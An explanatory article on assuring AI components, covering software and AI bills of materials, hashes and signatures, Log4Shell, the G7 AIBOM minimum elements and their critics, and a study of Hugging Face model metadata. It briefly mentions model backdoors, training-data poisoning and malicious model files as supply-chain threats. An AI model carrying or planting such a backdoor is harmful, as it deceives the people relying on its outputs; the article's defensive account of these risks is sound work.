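# Assurance of AI software components: bills of materials, certification and security standards shared among allies

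## What it means to assure a component of an AI system

A firm that sells an AI system usually takes a model that another firm trained, adjusts it with data that somebody else collected, and runs it on free software that volunteers maintain. Each of these separately made parts is a *component*. *Assurance* is the work of giving a buyer good reason to trust components it did not make and mostly cannot inspect. Governments and companies have borrowed most of their assurance methods from ordinary software and are still learning how well those methods work for models and datasets.

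Suppose a hospital buys a translation assistant so that nurses can talk with patients who do not share their language. The vendor started from an open-weight model, which is one whose *weights* (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. The vendor then fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on translated medical conversations bought from another company. Open-source libraries, free packages of ready-made code, load the model and run it on the hospital's server. When a patient speaks, the assistant sends the recording to an outside service that turns speech into text. The hospital signed one contract, with the vendor, but it also depends on the model's developer, the company that sold the dataset, the libraries' maintainers and the speech-to-text service, as well as the maintainers of any other libraries that those libraries use.

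### What can go wrong with each part

In March 2026 the security agencies of eight states, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), published joint guidance on the parts of an AI system, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The agencies sort these parts into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The hospital's server, including its processors and their built-in software, is therefore a component too, though its risks mostly resemble those of any other computer. Components in the other four categories can fail in quite different ways.

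| Component | Known flaw | Tampering in transit | Dishonest or coerced maker | Loss of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Users have reported that it confuses dosage units in one language | A look-alike download carries code that runs when the file loads | A hidden trigger makes it drop the word "not" | The developer withdraws it; the hospital keeps its copy but gets no corrected version |
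| Fine-tuning dataset | Wrong drug names | An intruder alters rows on the seller's download server | The seller plants the rows that teach the trigger | The licence ends and the vendor cannot retrain |
| Libraries | A published hole lets outsiders run their own code | The vendor installs a package with a nearly identical name | A maintainer slips in malicious code | The volunteers stop maintaining it |
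| Speech service | The provider runs unpatched servers | An attacker alters its replies on the way back | The provider copies patients' voices for a government | The provider closes, and the assistant goes deaf the same day |

Several of these have already happened. According to NCSC-NZ and its partners, malicious model files still get past the security checks of popular sharing platforms, and in 2024 an attacker compromised a published AI library so that its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The agencies also report that attackers are poisoning training data by planting altered examples in it. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often any of this happens. The hidden trigger in the table is called a *backdoor*. The model behaves normally until a condition chosen by the attacker occurs, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing.

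Even an honest maker can pose a security risk. Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days of finding them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, worried in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that this lets the Chinese state learn of flaws before anyone has fixed them.

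### What a buyer can ask for

Nobody at the hospital can judge a model by reading its weights, but the hospital can ask its vendor for a record of what is inside the product, a certificate or declaration about it, and adherence to a security baseline that many buyers share. Vendors sometimes offer one of these as if it were another, so it helps to distinguish what a buyer can learn from each.

A record shows what a component contains. For ordinary software, this record is a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on one another. In *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in fourteen other countries compare it to a list of ingredients. An ordinary SBOM for the translation assistant would name the libraries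 and probably nothing else. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that this is too little for AI, because the dataset, the training code and the weights often belong to different organisations and change whenever somebody retrains the model. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) adds the models, the datasets and how they were produced. The cyber-security agencies of the G7 countries have listed its minimum elements, and NCSC-NZ and its partners advise buyers to require both kinds of bill.

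With a certificate or declaration, someone vouches that a component meets a stated standard. *Conformity assessment* covers any procedure for showing that a product meets a set of requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish declaration from certification by who makes the statement. A supplier makes a declaration, which is usually called *self-attestation* when it concerns the supplier's own practices and nobody outside checks it. *Certification* comes from a body independent of both maker and user, after an evaluation.

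US agencies have disagreed about how far to trust a supplier's own declaration. In 2022, NIST advised federal buyers to accept self-attestation unless the risk called for a review by the buyer's own staff or an outsider, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022). The Defense Department had meanwhile started a scheme with independent checks because it had found its contractors' declarations unreliable. Under Carnahan and Phelps's sensible test, a declaration is generally suitable when a failure would do little harm, the law punishes suppliers of faulty products, or someone can take those products off the market. A mistranslated dose does a lot of harm, and a recall can't help a patient who has already swallowed the tablets. On that reasoning, the hospital should want an outside evaluation of the assistant,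 or at least do its own.

A certificate applies only within its scope, which buyers forget to read. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a coffee pot, a standard for the cord alone does not show whether the heating element is safe. Likewise, the speech service might hold a genuine certificate for information security management. That certificate would cover the company's procedures and would not show the hospital whether the service understands Somali. If the vendor fine-tunes the model again in June, a certificate issued for the model in May applies to a different set of weights.

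The third request concerns how much security is enough. A hospital that writes its own list of demands may leave out something important, and few vendors will rebuild a product for one customer. A *security baseline* is a minimum set of practices that several parties agree to expect. The 2026 joint guidance contains many practices that could go into one, such as quarantining and testing outside data before use, preferring model file formats that cannot carry executable code, and keeping a register of approved model versions. Somebody still has to declare or certify that a particular vendor meets the baseline.

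None of this keeps the speech service running, so the hospital also needs contract terms that cover loss of supply. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest including continuity requirements and rights to audit the provider.

### How to check that a file is the right file

A bill of materials might list the model as "medical-base, version 2". Anyone can put that name on a different file, so a useful record also includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The example below uses SHA-256, a common method, to check a file that contains only two words. The first row shows the hash the maker published.

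| File | Contents | Start of the hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's original | hello world | b94d27b9934d3e08 | |
| First download | hello world | b94d27b9934d3e08 | Match: the check passes |
| Second download | Hello world | 64ec88ca00b268e5 | No match: the check fails |

Changing the case of one letter produced a different SHA-256 hash. Ciphers Online's *SHA-256 Hash Generator* shows both 64-character hashes in full, and any laptop can recompute them. The hospital's vendor can compute the hash of a model file of many gigabytes in the same way.

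An intruder who can replace the file on a download page can also replace the hash published beside it. A *digital signature* addresses this problem by tying the hash to a secret key that only the maker holds. Anyone can use the maker's matching public key to confirm that the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement file.

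Both tools address tampering in transit but don't protect against a malicious developer. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that such checks show only that a component matches what its source published, so they miss any change made before publication. A developer who plants a backdoor and then signs the weights produces a valid signature.

*Provenance* goes further back, to where a component came from, who made it, from what, and by which steps. Today a buyer mostly learns this from model cards, the descriptive pages published alongside models. Safronov and colleagues point out that developers write these themselves and that nothing in them enforces a check. They propose signing the hashes of the dataset, the training code and the resulting weights and linking them, so that a buyer can trace the weights back to the data. They list the detection of poisoned data among the uses, though they caution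 that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". That use seems overstated, because comparing hashes catches rows changed after the signing, but the hashes would still match if the seller's dataset was already poisoned when it was signed.

### Log4Shell and the missing list

The best-known argument for keeping an inventory comes from ordinary software. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log events. In July 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a contributed feature that let the library look up data elsewhere while writing a log entry. Nobody noticed that an attacker could abuse it by getting the right text into a log, for instance by typing it into a web form. Log4j would treat that text as an instruction to contact a server the attacker chose, and would run the code it found there.

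An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a repaired version the next day. The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

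Once a fix was available, the hard part was finding where Log4j was used. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that no "customer list" for the library existed, since its developers neither manage nor know who uses it. Almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it by mid-December, and commercial products contained it too, often nested several components deep. Many organisations could not say whether they had it. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer, although it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

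An organisation with a complete, searchable list of its components could have started by searching it for Log4j. CISA and its partners wrote in 2025 that organisations with SBOMs had reported a relatively straightforward response, while those without often had to search by hand. The Board had earlier spoken with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j. The Board's account deserves more weight as a description of what happened, because the 2025 document names no organisation that used an SBOM this way. SBOMs at the time described the same fields in different ways and often lacked version numbers. Without a version number, an entry reading "Log4j" could not show whether a system was safe, because Apache issued three more releases in December as researchers found further flaws.

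The Board's findings support the general case for inventories, because the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, however they had learned it. But an inventory would not have helped them before November 2021, since for eight years even a perfect bill of materials would have listed Log4j as an ordinary component. A declaration about the developers' working practices might well have been accepted too, because the Board found that Apache had a well-established process for vetting, testing and approving code. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of the new feature could have found the flaw, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one in 2013.

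### Why allied states act together

Log4Shell also shows why one country has trouble dealing with this alone. An engineer in China found the flaw in a library that a US foundation supports and that organisations around the world were running. Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint advisory that December, and staff of the Dutch cyber-security centre helped CISA set up its public list of affected products. The hospital's assistant could easily be just as international, with its model, dataset and speech service coming from three countries.

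Suppliers have their own reason to want agreement. If the vendor sells the assistant in five countries and each demands its own evaluation, the vendor pays for five evaluations that give much the same result. Under *mutual recognition*, states accept certificates issued in one another's countries without repeating the evaluation. The Common Criteria arrangement for security products, for example, lists among its aims "to eliminate the burden of duplicating evaluations". The drawback is that each state has to rely on evaluators it does not supervise. Carnahan and Phelps describe one remedy, peer assessment, in which staff from one certifying body examine the competence of another.

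Software bills of materials (SBOMs) raise the same difficulty. CISA and its partners warn that if countries implement SBOMs differently, fewer organisations will adopt them and costs will rise. But their document does not bind the agencies that wrote it, and it leaves each country to decide what policy, if any, to base on SBOMs.

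## The G7 list of what an AI bill of materials should contain

If each vendor decided what to put in a bill of materials, a hospital with forty suppliers would receive forty different documents and could not search them together. Governments have therefore published lists of the fields a buyer should expect. The first lists covered ordinary software, and the list for AI grew out of them.

In May 2021 the US president ordered the Department of Commerce to define the "minimum elements" of an SBOM within 60 days. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had run open meetings on the subject since 2018, and participants had already drafted a good deal of material. The department published its list that July in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). The list has seven fields for each component: the supplier,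 the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, the larger piece of software that includes it, the author of the entry and the time of writing. An entry for the library behind Log4Shell might have read "Apache Software Foundation; Log4j; 2.14.1; included in the hospital's booking system", followed by a package identifier, the author's name and a date.

The department also said that authors had to list every component the product uses directly, in a machine-readable format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. They could stop at that first layer if they gave enough detail for others to trace the layers below. If they did not know whether a component had further parts, they had to mark a *known unknown* so that readers would not assume the list was complete. The department asked buyers to forgive occasional honest errors and said its list created no new federal requirements.

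A vendor could describe a model using these seven fields. The hospital's "medical-base, version 2" has a name, a version and a supplier like any library. But the fields don't cover the data the developer trained the model on, or the changes the vendor made to it afterwards.

### From seven fields to fifty

The cyber-security agencies of the G7 countries worked on that problem in their joint Cybersecurity Working Group. Their first paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) posted on 12 June 2025, described what an "SBOM for AI", their name for an AIBOM, should achieve. It sorted the possible contents into broad groups called clusters and left the individual fields for later.

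That September, a wider group of governments made the general case for SBOMs in the joint vision from CISA and its partners, which has no list of fields. Eighteen agencies signed it, two of them American. (CISA's press release credits 19 international partners, but the document names 16.) The agencies' main argument was that without an SBOM, a company learns that its software contains a flawed component only when its supplier tells it, and the supplier may be waiting to hear from its own supplier. If every company in the chain has an SBOM, each can check for itself on the day the flaw becomes public. The agencies also acknowledged that an SBOM is only data, so somebody still has to compare it with databases of known flaws.

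Specialists from the G7 agencies worked out the AI fields between August 2025 and February 2026. They met online and in hybrid sessions and settled the contents by consensus, adding some clusters and dropping others along the way. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released the result, *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* (2026). Seven national agencies published it together with the European Commission:

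- Germany's BSI
- Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN)
- France's National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI)
- Canada's Communications Security Establishment
- the US agency CISA
- the UK's National Cyber Security Centre
- Japan's National Cybersecurity Office

Italy and Germany led the work on the list, which spanned Canada's G7 presidency in 2025 and France's in 2026. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI congratulated its Italian and German counterparts on negotiating the list.

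The G7 list has 50 fields under its seven cluster headings. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a critical memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the total at 48 without showing the count.

| Cluster | Fields | What the main ones record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the bill, when, with which tool and at what stage of development; the author's signature; how components relate to one another |
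| System | 9 | The product's name, version and producer; its components; where data travels; the intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, design, training methods and known weaknesses |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, contents, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system; a link to a bill of materials for the hardware, if one exists |
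| Security | 4 | Protective measures; certificates; where to find the producer's security contact; a link to known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests; operating figures such as uptime and speed |

The metadata cluster describes the bill itself. The author records whether the bill was generated from source code or by scanning the finished product, because the two can differ. The cluster also has a field for relationships between components. The G7 agencies allow two kinds, in which one component either includes another or is "largely derived from" it. A fine-tuned model needs the second kind. For example, the vendor's translation model is derived from medical-base but does not contain it as a separate part.

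In the system cluster, the data-flow field covers the outside services that the product calls. The hospital would find its speech-to-text provider there, but not in a list of files on its own server. A neighbouring field covers what happens to the data, including whether the producer logs it or uses it to improve its models. These fields may be the most useful in the bill for a hospital that sends patients' voices to another company.

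The models cluster is the longest. The author lists each model's name, version and hash, and describes its known limitations and its *lineage*, meaning the earlier models it came from. The producer field can name several companies, for instance one that trained the base model and another that fine-tuned it. The author also records the kinds of training each model went through, and whether its licence covers only the weights or also opens up the data and training method.

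For datasets, the provenance field covers who contributed the data, how they collected it, and how it was cleaned and labelled. For synthetic data, it covers how the data was generated. The datasets cluster includes a hash but oddly lacks a field for the method that produced it, which the models cluster has, and a field for a version or date. If the company that sold the hospital's vendor its medical conversations updates them every month, each edition would appear under the same name. The hashes would differ, but they would not show which edition was newer.

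The smaller clusters mostly point to other material. The security cluster links to a database of known flaws, since a list of them in the bill would soon be out of date. This follows the Department of Commerce's 2021 advice to keep lists of flaws separate from the bill, because a bill describes software at one moment while researchers go on finding flaws in it. The performance cluster fits that advice badly. Uptime and the average time to resolve an incident change from month to month, so the figures in a bill written in May may be wrong by August.

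### What the hospital would receive

The invented extract below shows how the hospital's vendor might fill in some fields of the G7 list in June 2026, after fine-tuning its model again.

| Part of the assistant | G7 field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The bill itself | SBOM author | The vendor |
| The bill itself | SBOM generation context | After build |
| Whole system | Intended application area | Healthcare, near real time |
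| Whole system | System data flow | Patient's voice to the outside speech service; text back to the hospital's server; translation to the nurse's screen |
| Translation model | Model version | June 2026 release |
| Translation model | Model description | Fine-tuned from medical-base 2; confuses dosage units in one language |
| Translation model | Model hash value | SHA-256 hash of the weights file |
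| Training data for medical-base 2 | Dataset provenance | Unknown |
| Training data for medical-base 2 | Dataset hash | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning data | Dataset provenance | Bought from a data company; original clinics unknown |
| Fine-tuning data | Dataset sensitivity | Medical conversations, with patients' names removed |
| Speech service | Model version | Unknown |
| Speech service | Model hash value | Unknown |
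| Hospital's server | Infrastructure hardware | No hardware bill available |

If researchers report a backdoor in medical-base 2, the hospital can search the bill of materials and find that it is the parent of the translation model, even though the vendor sells its product under another name. The hospital also learns about the dosage problem before a nurse runs into it.

The vendor downloaded medical-base 2 but has never seen the data the model's developer used, so it cannot hash that data or say where it came from. It also cannot hash the speech service's model, because the file never leaves the provider's computers. If the provider replaces that model, the hospital's bill will not show the change.

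The provenance fields will often be empty for the most widely used models because, as Friedman and Leiserson explain, many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The G7 agencies tell authors to write "unknown" when they lack the version of a tool, system or model, or the hash of a model, but give no such instruction for any dataset field. An author could therefore leave out a dataset field, and a buyer would not know whether the author had looked for the information.

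### The July 2026 update for all software

Two and a half months after the G7 list, the US government and its partners replaced the 2021 list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials. CISA's draft of August 2025 received more than 90 public comments, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*. CISA published the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July. Three US agencies and 15 from other countries signed it, including the BSI, ACN and ANSSI. Britain's agency did not, although it had signed the G7 list in May. The new elements apply to all software, including AI, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

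The agencies kept the original seven fields, with some changes of name and definition, and added ten. Seven of the new fields describe the bill itself: the author's signature, the bill's version, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, and the stage of development at which the author made it. The other three give each component's hash, hashing method and licence. In 2021 the Department of Commerce had already recommended hashes, licences and the stage of development to buyers who wanted more than the minimum, and encouraged signatures. Five years later the agencies judged that the tools had improved enough for buyers to expect these fields from everyone.

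The agencies made a bigger change to how much of the software a bill has to cover. It should now list every component, including those inside other components, rather than only the first layer. If the product contains two differing copies of a library, the bill should list both. Log4j was often nested inside other components, where a bill that met the 2021 minimum might not have listed it, and a product could contain both a repaired copy and an old one. If a bill covers every component and Log4j is not on it, a buyer can conclude that the product does not contain Log4j, provided the list is accurate. The agencies point out that a signature on the bill does not prove it is complete, and that checking this takes separate work, such as scanning the finished product.

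The 2026 agencies also expect accurate data, and they tell buyers they may consider errors when judging a supplier's risk. In 2021 the department had asked buyers to tolerate mistakes, arguing that it was better to start at once than to wait for perfection.

The third major change concerns known unknowns, a term that in 2021 applied to missing information about a component's further parts. Under the new rules, an author who leaves any field empty should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. Buyers may treat a bill as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component. This improves the hospital's position. In the sample bill, the vendor knows which company sold it the medical conversations but left out the name, perhaps because the contract forbids naming it. Under the July rule, the vendor would have to mark the name as withheld, and the hospital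 could ask for it in negotiations.

The rule works less well further up the supply chain. The developer of medical-base 2 knows what data it used but is keeping that secret. The vendor, which wrote the bill, does not know, so it can truthfully enter "unknown", and readers cannot tell that the developer is withholding the information. Only a bill from the developer itself, which the vendor could link to its own, would show "withheld".

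The July update lets a bill of materials omit files that are not code. These include datasets and, arguably, model weights, which are numbers that other software loads. A vendor who followed only the update might therefore list every library correctly but leave out the model. The agencies do count AI systems among the components that a bill can list, but they add no fields specific to AI and refer readers to the G7 list for those.

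The G7 agencies intend the two lists to work together, with the AI fields added to the general ones. All 17 general fields have counterparts in the G7 list, often in nearly identical words, but there are some differences. The July general list defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate, and it lacks the G7's option of recording that one component derives from another. It also allows only one producer per component, while the G7 list allows several for a model. A vendor that follows both has to decide whether to name one producer or two for its fine-tuned model. These differences are small, but CISA put its name to both versions within three months, less than a year after it had warned about divergent implementations.

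### Friedman and Leiserson's objections

Friedman spent more than a decade in the US government, at NTIA and then CISA, leading much of the work on SBOMs, so he has unusual experience of getting such a list adopted and some attachment to the way he did it. He and Leiserson support AI bills of materials and think the G7 agencies identified useful categories of information, but they argue that the list does not work as a minimum.

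Friedman and Leiserson first object to the status of the G7 list. They argue that NTIA's list set a baseline, whereas the G7 elements cannot serve as one because the G7 agencies state that these elements "are not mandatory". As stated, the same reasoning would apply to NTIA's list, since the Department of Commerce also denied in 2021 that it was creating federal requirements. The agencies that signed the July 2026 update wrote much the same. None of the three lists is binding by itself, yet NTIA's list still spread. Friedman and Leiserson credit it with shaping regulation in the United States and abroad, and they cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs in June 2026.

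A narrower version of the objection does hold. In 2021 the department used the word "must" for requirements such as listing every top-level component, so a buyer could tell when a document fell short. The G7 agencies only suggest their elements and never identify which omissions would make a bill inadequate. A vendor could leave thirty fields blank and still call the result a G7 bill of materials. Friedman and Leiserson worry that this uncertainty will lead some companies to do too little and others to collect expensive data that does nothing to reduce risk.

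They also complain that some fields are too vague for two companies to fill in alike, singling out "security controls" and "model input-output properties". The criticism of the first is fair. The G7 examples range from encryption and physical controls to "administrative measures", and a vendor could satisfy the field by writing "access controls" without explaining who has access to what. A hospital comparing two vendors would learn little from it. The criticism of the second is weaker, because that field covers things such as whether a model handles text or sound and how much text it can take in at once, which most developers already publish in comparable terms.

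The third objection is about who helped write the list. Friedman and Leiserson believe that the 2021 list succeeded because software companies, open-source developers and security researchers had helped to write it and were willing to use it. Government experts wrote the G7 list, and the agencies' account of the process mentions no public consultation. CISA, by contrast, invited comments on a draft of the general list at about the time the G7 experts began their work. It is hard to know whether consultation would have produced a better AI list, but people who work with datasets would probably have noticed that dates and hash methods were missing from the dataset cluster.

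### A smaller set of fields

Friedman and Leiserson propose a starting set of 18 "foundational" fields, nine for datasets and nine for models, in place of the G7 list. They would include a field if suppliers can readily get the information, it helps people respond to security threats, and different companies would fill it in consistently. Their proposal also requires a full SBOM for the software. They name five more fields that they consider useful but not ready.

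| | For each dataset | For each model | Difficulties they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; version or date; location | Name; version or release identifier; other identifiers | Names are not unique, and some datasets change constantly |
| Integrity | Integrity reference | Integrity reference | Very large or scattered collections are hard to hash |
| Terms of use | Sensitivity; licence | Licence | No universal scheme exists for labelling sensitivity |
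| Provenance | Supplier; creator; supporting documentation | Supplier; origin; lineage; supporting documentation | Retraining and merging blur a model's ancestry, and software cannot easily read the documents |
| Not ready yet | Underlying sources; lineage; country of origin; processing history | Role in the system | Suppliers may not have the information, or may describe it in different ways |

A dataset's location is a download address if the data is public, and otherwise a note that it came from a private source. An integrity reference is a hash or equivalent, which also lets a buyer check whether a dataset is identical to one already found to be compromised. Sensitivity covers whether the data is, for example, personal, proprietary, classified or subject to export controls, and could be recorded using a standard set of tags. Supporting documentation means model cards and similar pages.

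The most useful refinement is separating supplier from origin. If the hospital's vendor got medical-base 2 from a file-sharing platform, the platform is the supplier and the developer is the origin. Something could go wrong at either point. A look-alike download, for example, comes from a bad supplier even though the origin entry looks right. The G7 agencies have a single producer field for models, which they define as the originator, so it is easy to lose track of how the file reached the vendor.

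The fields in the bottom row are hard for different reasons. Developers assemble modern datasets from many countries, so a dataset may have no single country of origin. If somebody filtered the data before the current owner acquired it, the owner may not know what was removed. A finite list of model roles, such as a base model or a smaller one that works alongside it, seems possible to the authors, but the terms are still changing.

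The gap between this set and the G7 list is narrower than the memo's tone suggests. Friedman and Leiserson would keep a field even when suppliers are secretive, and want whoever compiles the bill of materials to record missing provenance as a known unknown. They hope visible gaps will embarrass suppliers into more openness, especially if customers press for it. Their draft wording for legislators lists 21 fields that an official would have to "consider", including the four dataset fields from the "not ready" row. They also suggest that buyers use contracts obliging vendors to know what is in their products. Both they and the G7 want to know where the data came from, but Friedman and Leiserson mostly leave out the system, security and performance clusters.

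### The case for a long list

The G7 agencies wanted to capture features of AI systems that an ordinary SBOM has no place for, such as how the developer trained the system and where it sends data. They see the list as a description of what is reasonable to expect, and particular industries and countries may add to it. The agencies plan to extend the list as the technology changes, and ANSSI also expects revisions.

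Some suppliers have to gather much of the information anyway. According to Friedman and Leiserson, Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation of a system's design, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and testing. Vendors that already sell in Europe may therefore be able to fill in many of the extra fields largely by copying from that documentation. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the voluntary G7 guidance could also help companies meet at least some of their duties under the Act.

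The G7 list's breadth also matters to the hospital, whose most pressing question is whether the assistant gets doses right. The list includes a model's known weaknesses, so the dosage problem appears in the bill itself. With the smaller set, it would appear only in the linked documentation, if at all. Friedman and Leiserson chose that set's fields for cyber-security threats, which do not include errors such as confusing milligrams with micrograms.

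The two sides are partly thinking of different readers. When a warning comes out about a particular model or dataset, software has to search thousands of bills, and this works far better with a short list that everyone completes in the same way. A person choosing between two products gains more from the longer list, even if some entries are vague. The agencies could serve both by marking a small core of fields as essential and the rest as recommended, as the Department of Commerce did in 2021. Several of its recommended fields became part of the minimum five years later.

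### The field they left out

The G7 agencies also considered a field for how far a system makes decisions or acts on its own, but decided against it. They explained that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The agencies acknowledged that autonomy matters for security, and more so as developers build *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and services instead of only answering questions. Knowing a system's autonomy would help a buyer judge how much damage an attacker could do by compromising it.

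That explanation is not very convincing by itself. Governments also have different laws on personal data and training data, yet the agencies kept fields for both and noted that some jurisdictions may already cover them by law. A better reason may be that autonomy is hard to write down. Friedman and Leiserson also leave out such system-wide properties, and they caution that a bill of materials describes what a system consists of and cannot capture how it behaves at a given moment. An agent may be created for a single task, use outside tools with delegated authority, and disappear when the task is done, so a list the vendor wrote beforehand would not include it.

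The omission may still matter for more ordinary products. If the vendor's next release let the assistant write its translations straight into patients' records, the data-flow field would show the new connection, but the bill would not show whether a nurse checks each entry first.

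## What AI bills of materials contain in practice: 97,940 Hugging Face models

The G7 agencies and their critics disagree about which fields a bill should have. A vendor also has the more basic tasks of writing the bill in a format that other software can read and finding the information to fill it. For a model downloaded from a public site, most of that information has to come from what the publisher wrote on the download page. Researchers have measured how much information these pages provide by automatically generating bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models.

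### Two file formats

Friedman and Leiserson name SPDX and CycloneDX as the most common formats. Both began with ordinary software and have since added AI.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security tools and guidance. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to describe a model. The model is listed as a component alongside the libraries, and its entry contains a structured model card with fields for the training approach, architecture, test results, intended uses and known limitations. A dataset can be described briefly inside the card or have its own entry. The guide recommends the brief description for private data and gives the example of an invented health company that fine-tunes a public medical model, much as the hospital's vendor did.

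The entry also lists the model's ancestors, so the vendor would put medical-base 2 there. In the guide's entry for Qwen-7B, a language model from China, Alibaba Cloud is the manufacturer and Hugging Face is the supplier. CycloneDX already separates these two roles, which the G7 list merges into one producer field.

SPDX belongs to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Its version 3.0, released in April 2024, is divided into *profiles*, each a set of fields for a particular purpose. The AI and Dataset profiles build on others for licensing and software. A company can use the Dataset profile alone, which would suit the firm that sold the medical conversations. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations tend to choose SPDX to comply with licences and trace origins, and CycloneDX to manage security flaws.

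| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component with a model card inside it | An element described with the AI profile |
| Dataset | Inside the model card, or a component of its own | An element described with the Dataset profile |
| Formal status | Ecma International standard | ISO has standardised an earlier version; the project was preparing 3.0 for submission in 2025 |
| Planned changes | A thorough revision of the model card, which its designers based on an early Google toolkit | Fields for AI agents and fuller records of fine-tuning |

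These are not the only projects. The SPDX AI Working Group's *Publications* page lists eleven related efforts, including CycloneDX and the G7 group.

### How volunteers chose the SPDX fields

Rajbahadur and several co-authors belonged to the group that wrote the AI and Dataset profiles. The group formed in 2021, was open to anyone, and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings and 92 people had attended, though only 20 came to more than six. The process was roughly as open as Friedman and Leiserson thought the G7 list's should have been, even if a fairly small core probably did most of the work.

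The group considered 103 candidate fields, many of them from model cards and similar documents. It kept the relevant ones that could be represented and that members agreed were necessary. Rajbahadur and colleagues count 36 fields in the result, but they also give 20 for the AI profile and 18 for the Dataset profile. Those add up to 38, so perhaps two fields appear in both. Eleven fields are compulsory.

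The group cut so many fields because practitioners had objected to early drafts that tried to record everything. Most organisations don't keep such detailed information. A full bill for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes, and even the creators of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image datasets for training AI, never fully disclosed where the pictures came from. The group therefore settled for simpler fields, such as a single field for known biases instead of a catalogue of every possible kind.

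Rajbahadur and colleagues then checked the profiles against laws, industry uses and interviews with ten practitioners. The profiles could hold 13 of the 14 items they drew from the registration rules of the EU's AI Act. This test is fairly easy to pass, and they acknowledge that the profiles match medical-device rules well partly because those rules call for free-text summaries, which fit into almost any general field.

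In 2024, staff at a large software company tried to complete bills of materials for other firms' models automatically, by reading web pages and querying services such as Hugging Face, and could fill 40 per cent of the fields. This saves labour, as Rajbahadur and colleagues point out, but somebody would still have to find the information for the other 60 per cent by hand, if it exists.

### Scoring the bills

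Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tried the automatic approach on a far larger scale in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected the records of all 2,942,466 public models that Hugging Face's interface returned. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent of the total, because these showed some sign of reuse and because Hugging Face limits the rate of queries.

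The researchers ran the OWASP AIBOM Generator on each model. According to SC Media, Helen Oakley and Dmitry Raidman introduced this free tool at a security conference in 2025 and gave it to OWASP that December. Given a model's name, the generator reads its Hugging Face page and configuration files, writes a CycloneDX bill of materials, and scores it out of 100. Many of the fields it checks have SPDX names, which fits OWASP's description of the output as "aligned with SPDX standards".

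The score has five categories. *Required fields* are the four entries that make the file a valid CycloneDX bill. *Metadata* covers things such as the model's purpose and supplier, and *component basics* its name, version and licence. *Model card* covers datasets, limitations, safety and similar matters, and *external references* are links to places such as the source code or a research paper. Each category earns points in proportion to the fields that are filled:

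category points = (filled fields ÷ all fields in the category) × weight

final score = sum of the category points × penalty factor

The penalty lowers the total by 10 per cent if the bill lacks two or three fields that the tool treats as critical, or by 20 per cent if the bill lacks four or more. Lacking five or more "important" fields lowers the total by a further 5 per cent.

The table below applies the weights to the study's averages. Its last column applies them to the lowest result any model got in each category.

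| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points | Lowest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
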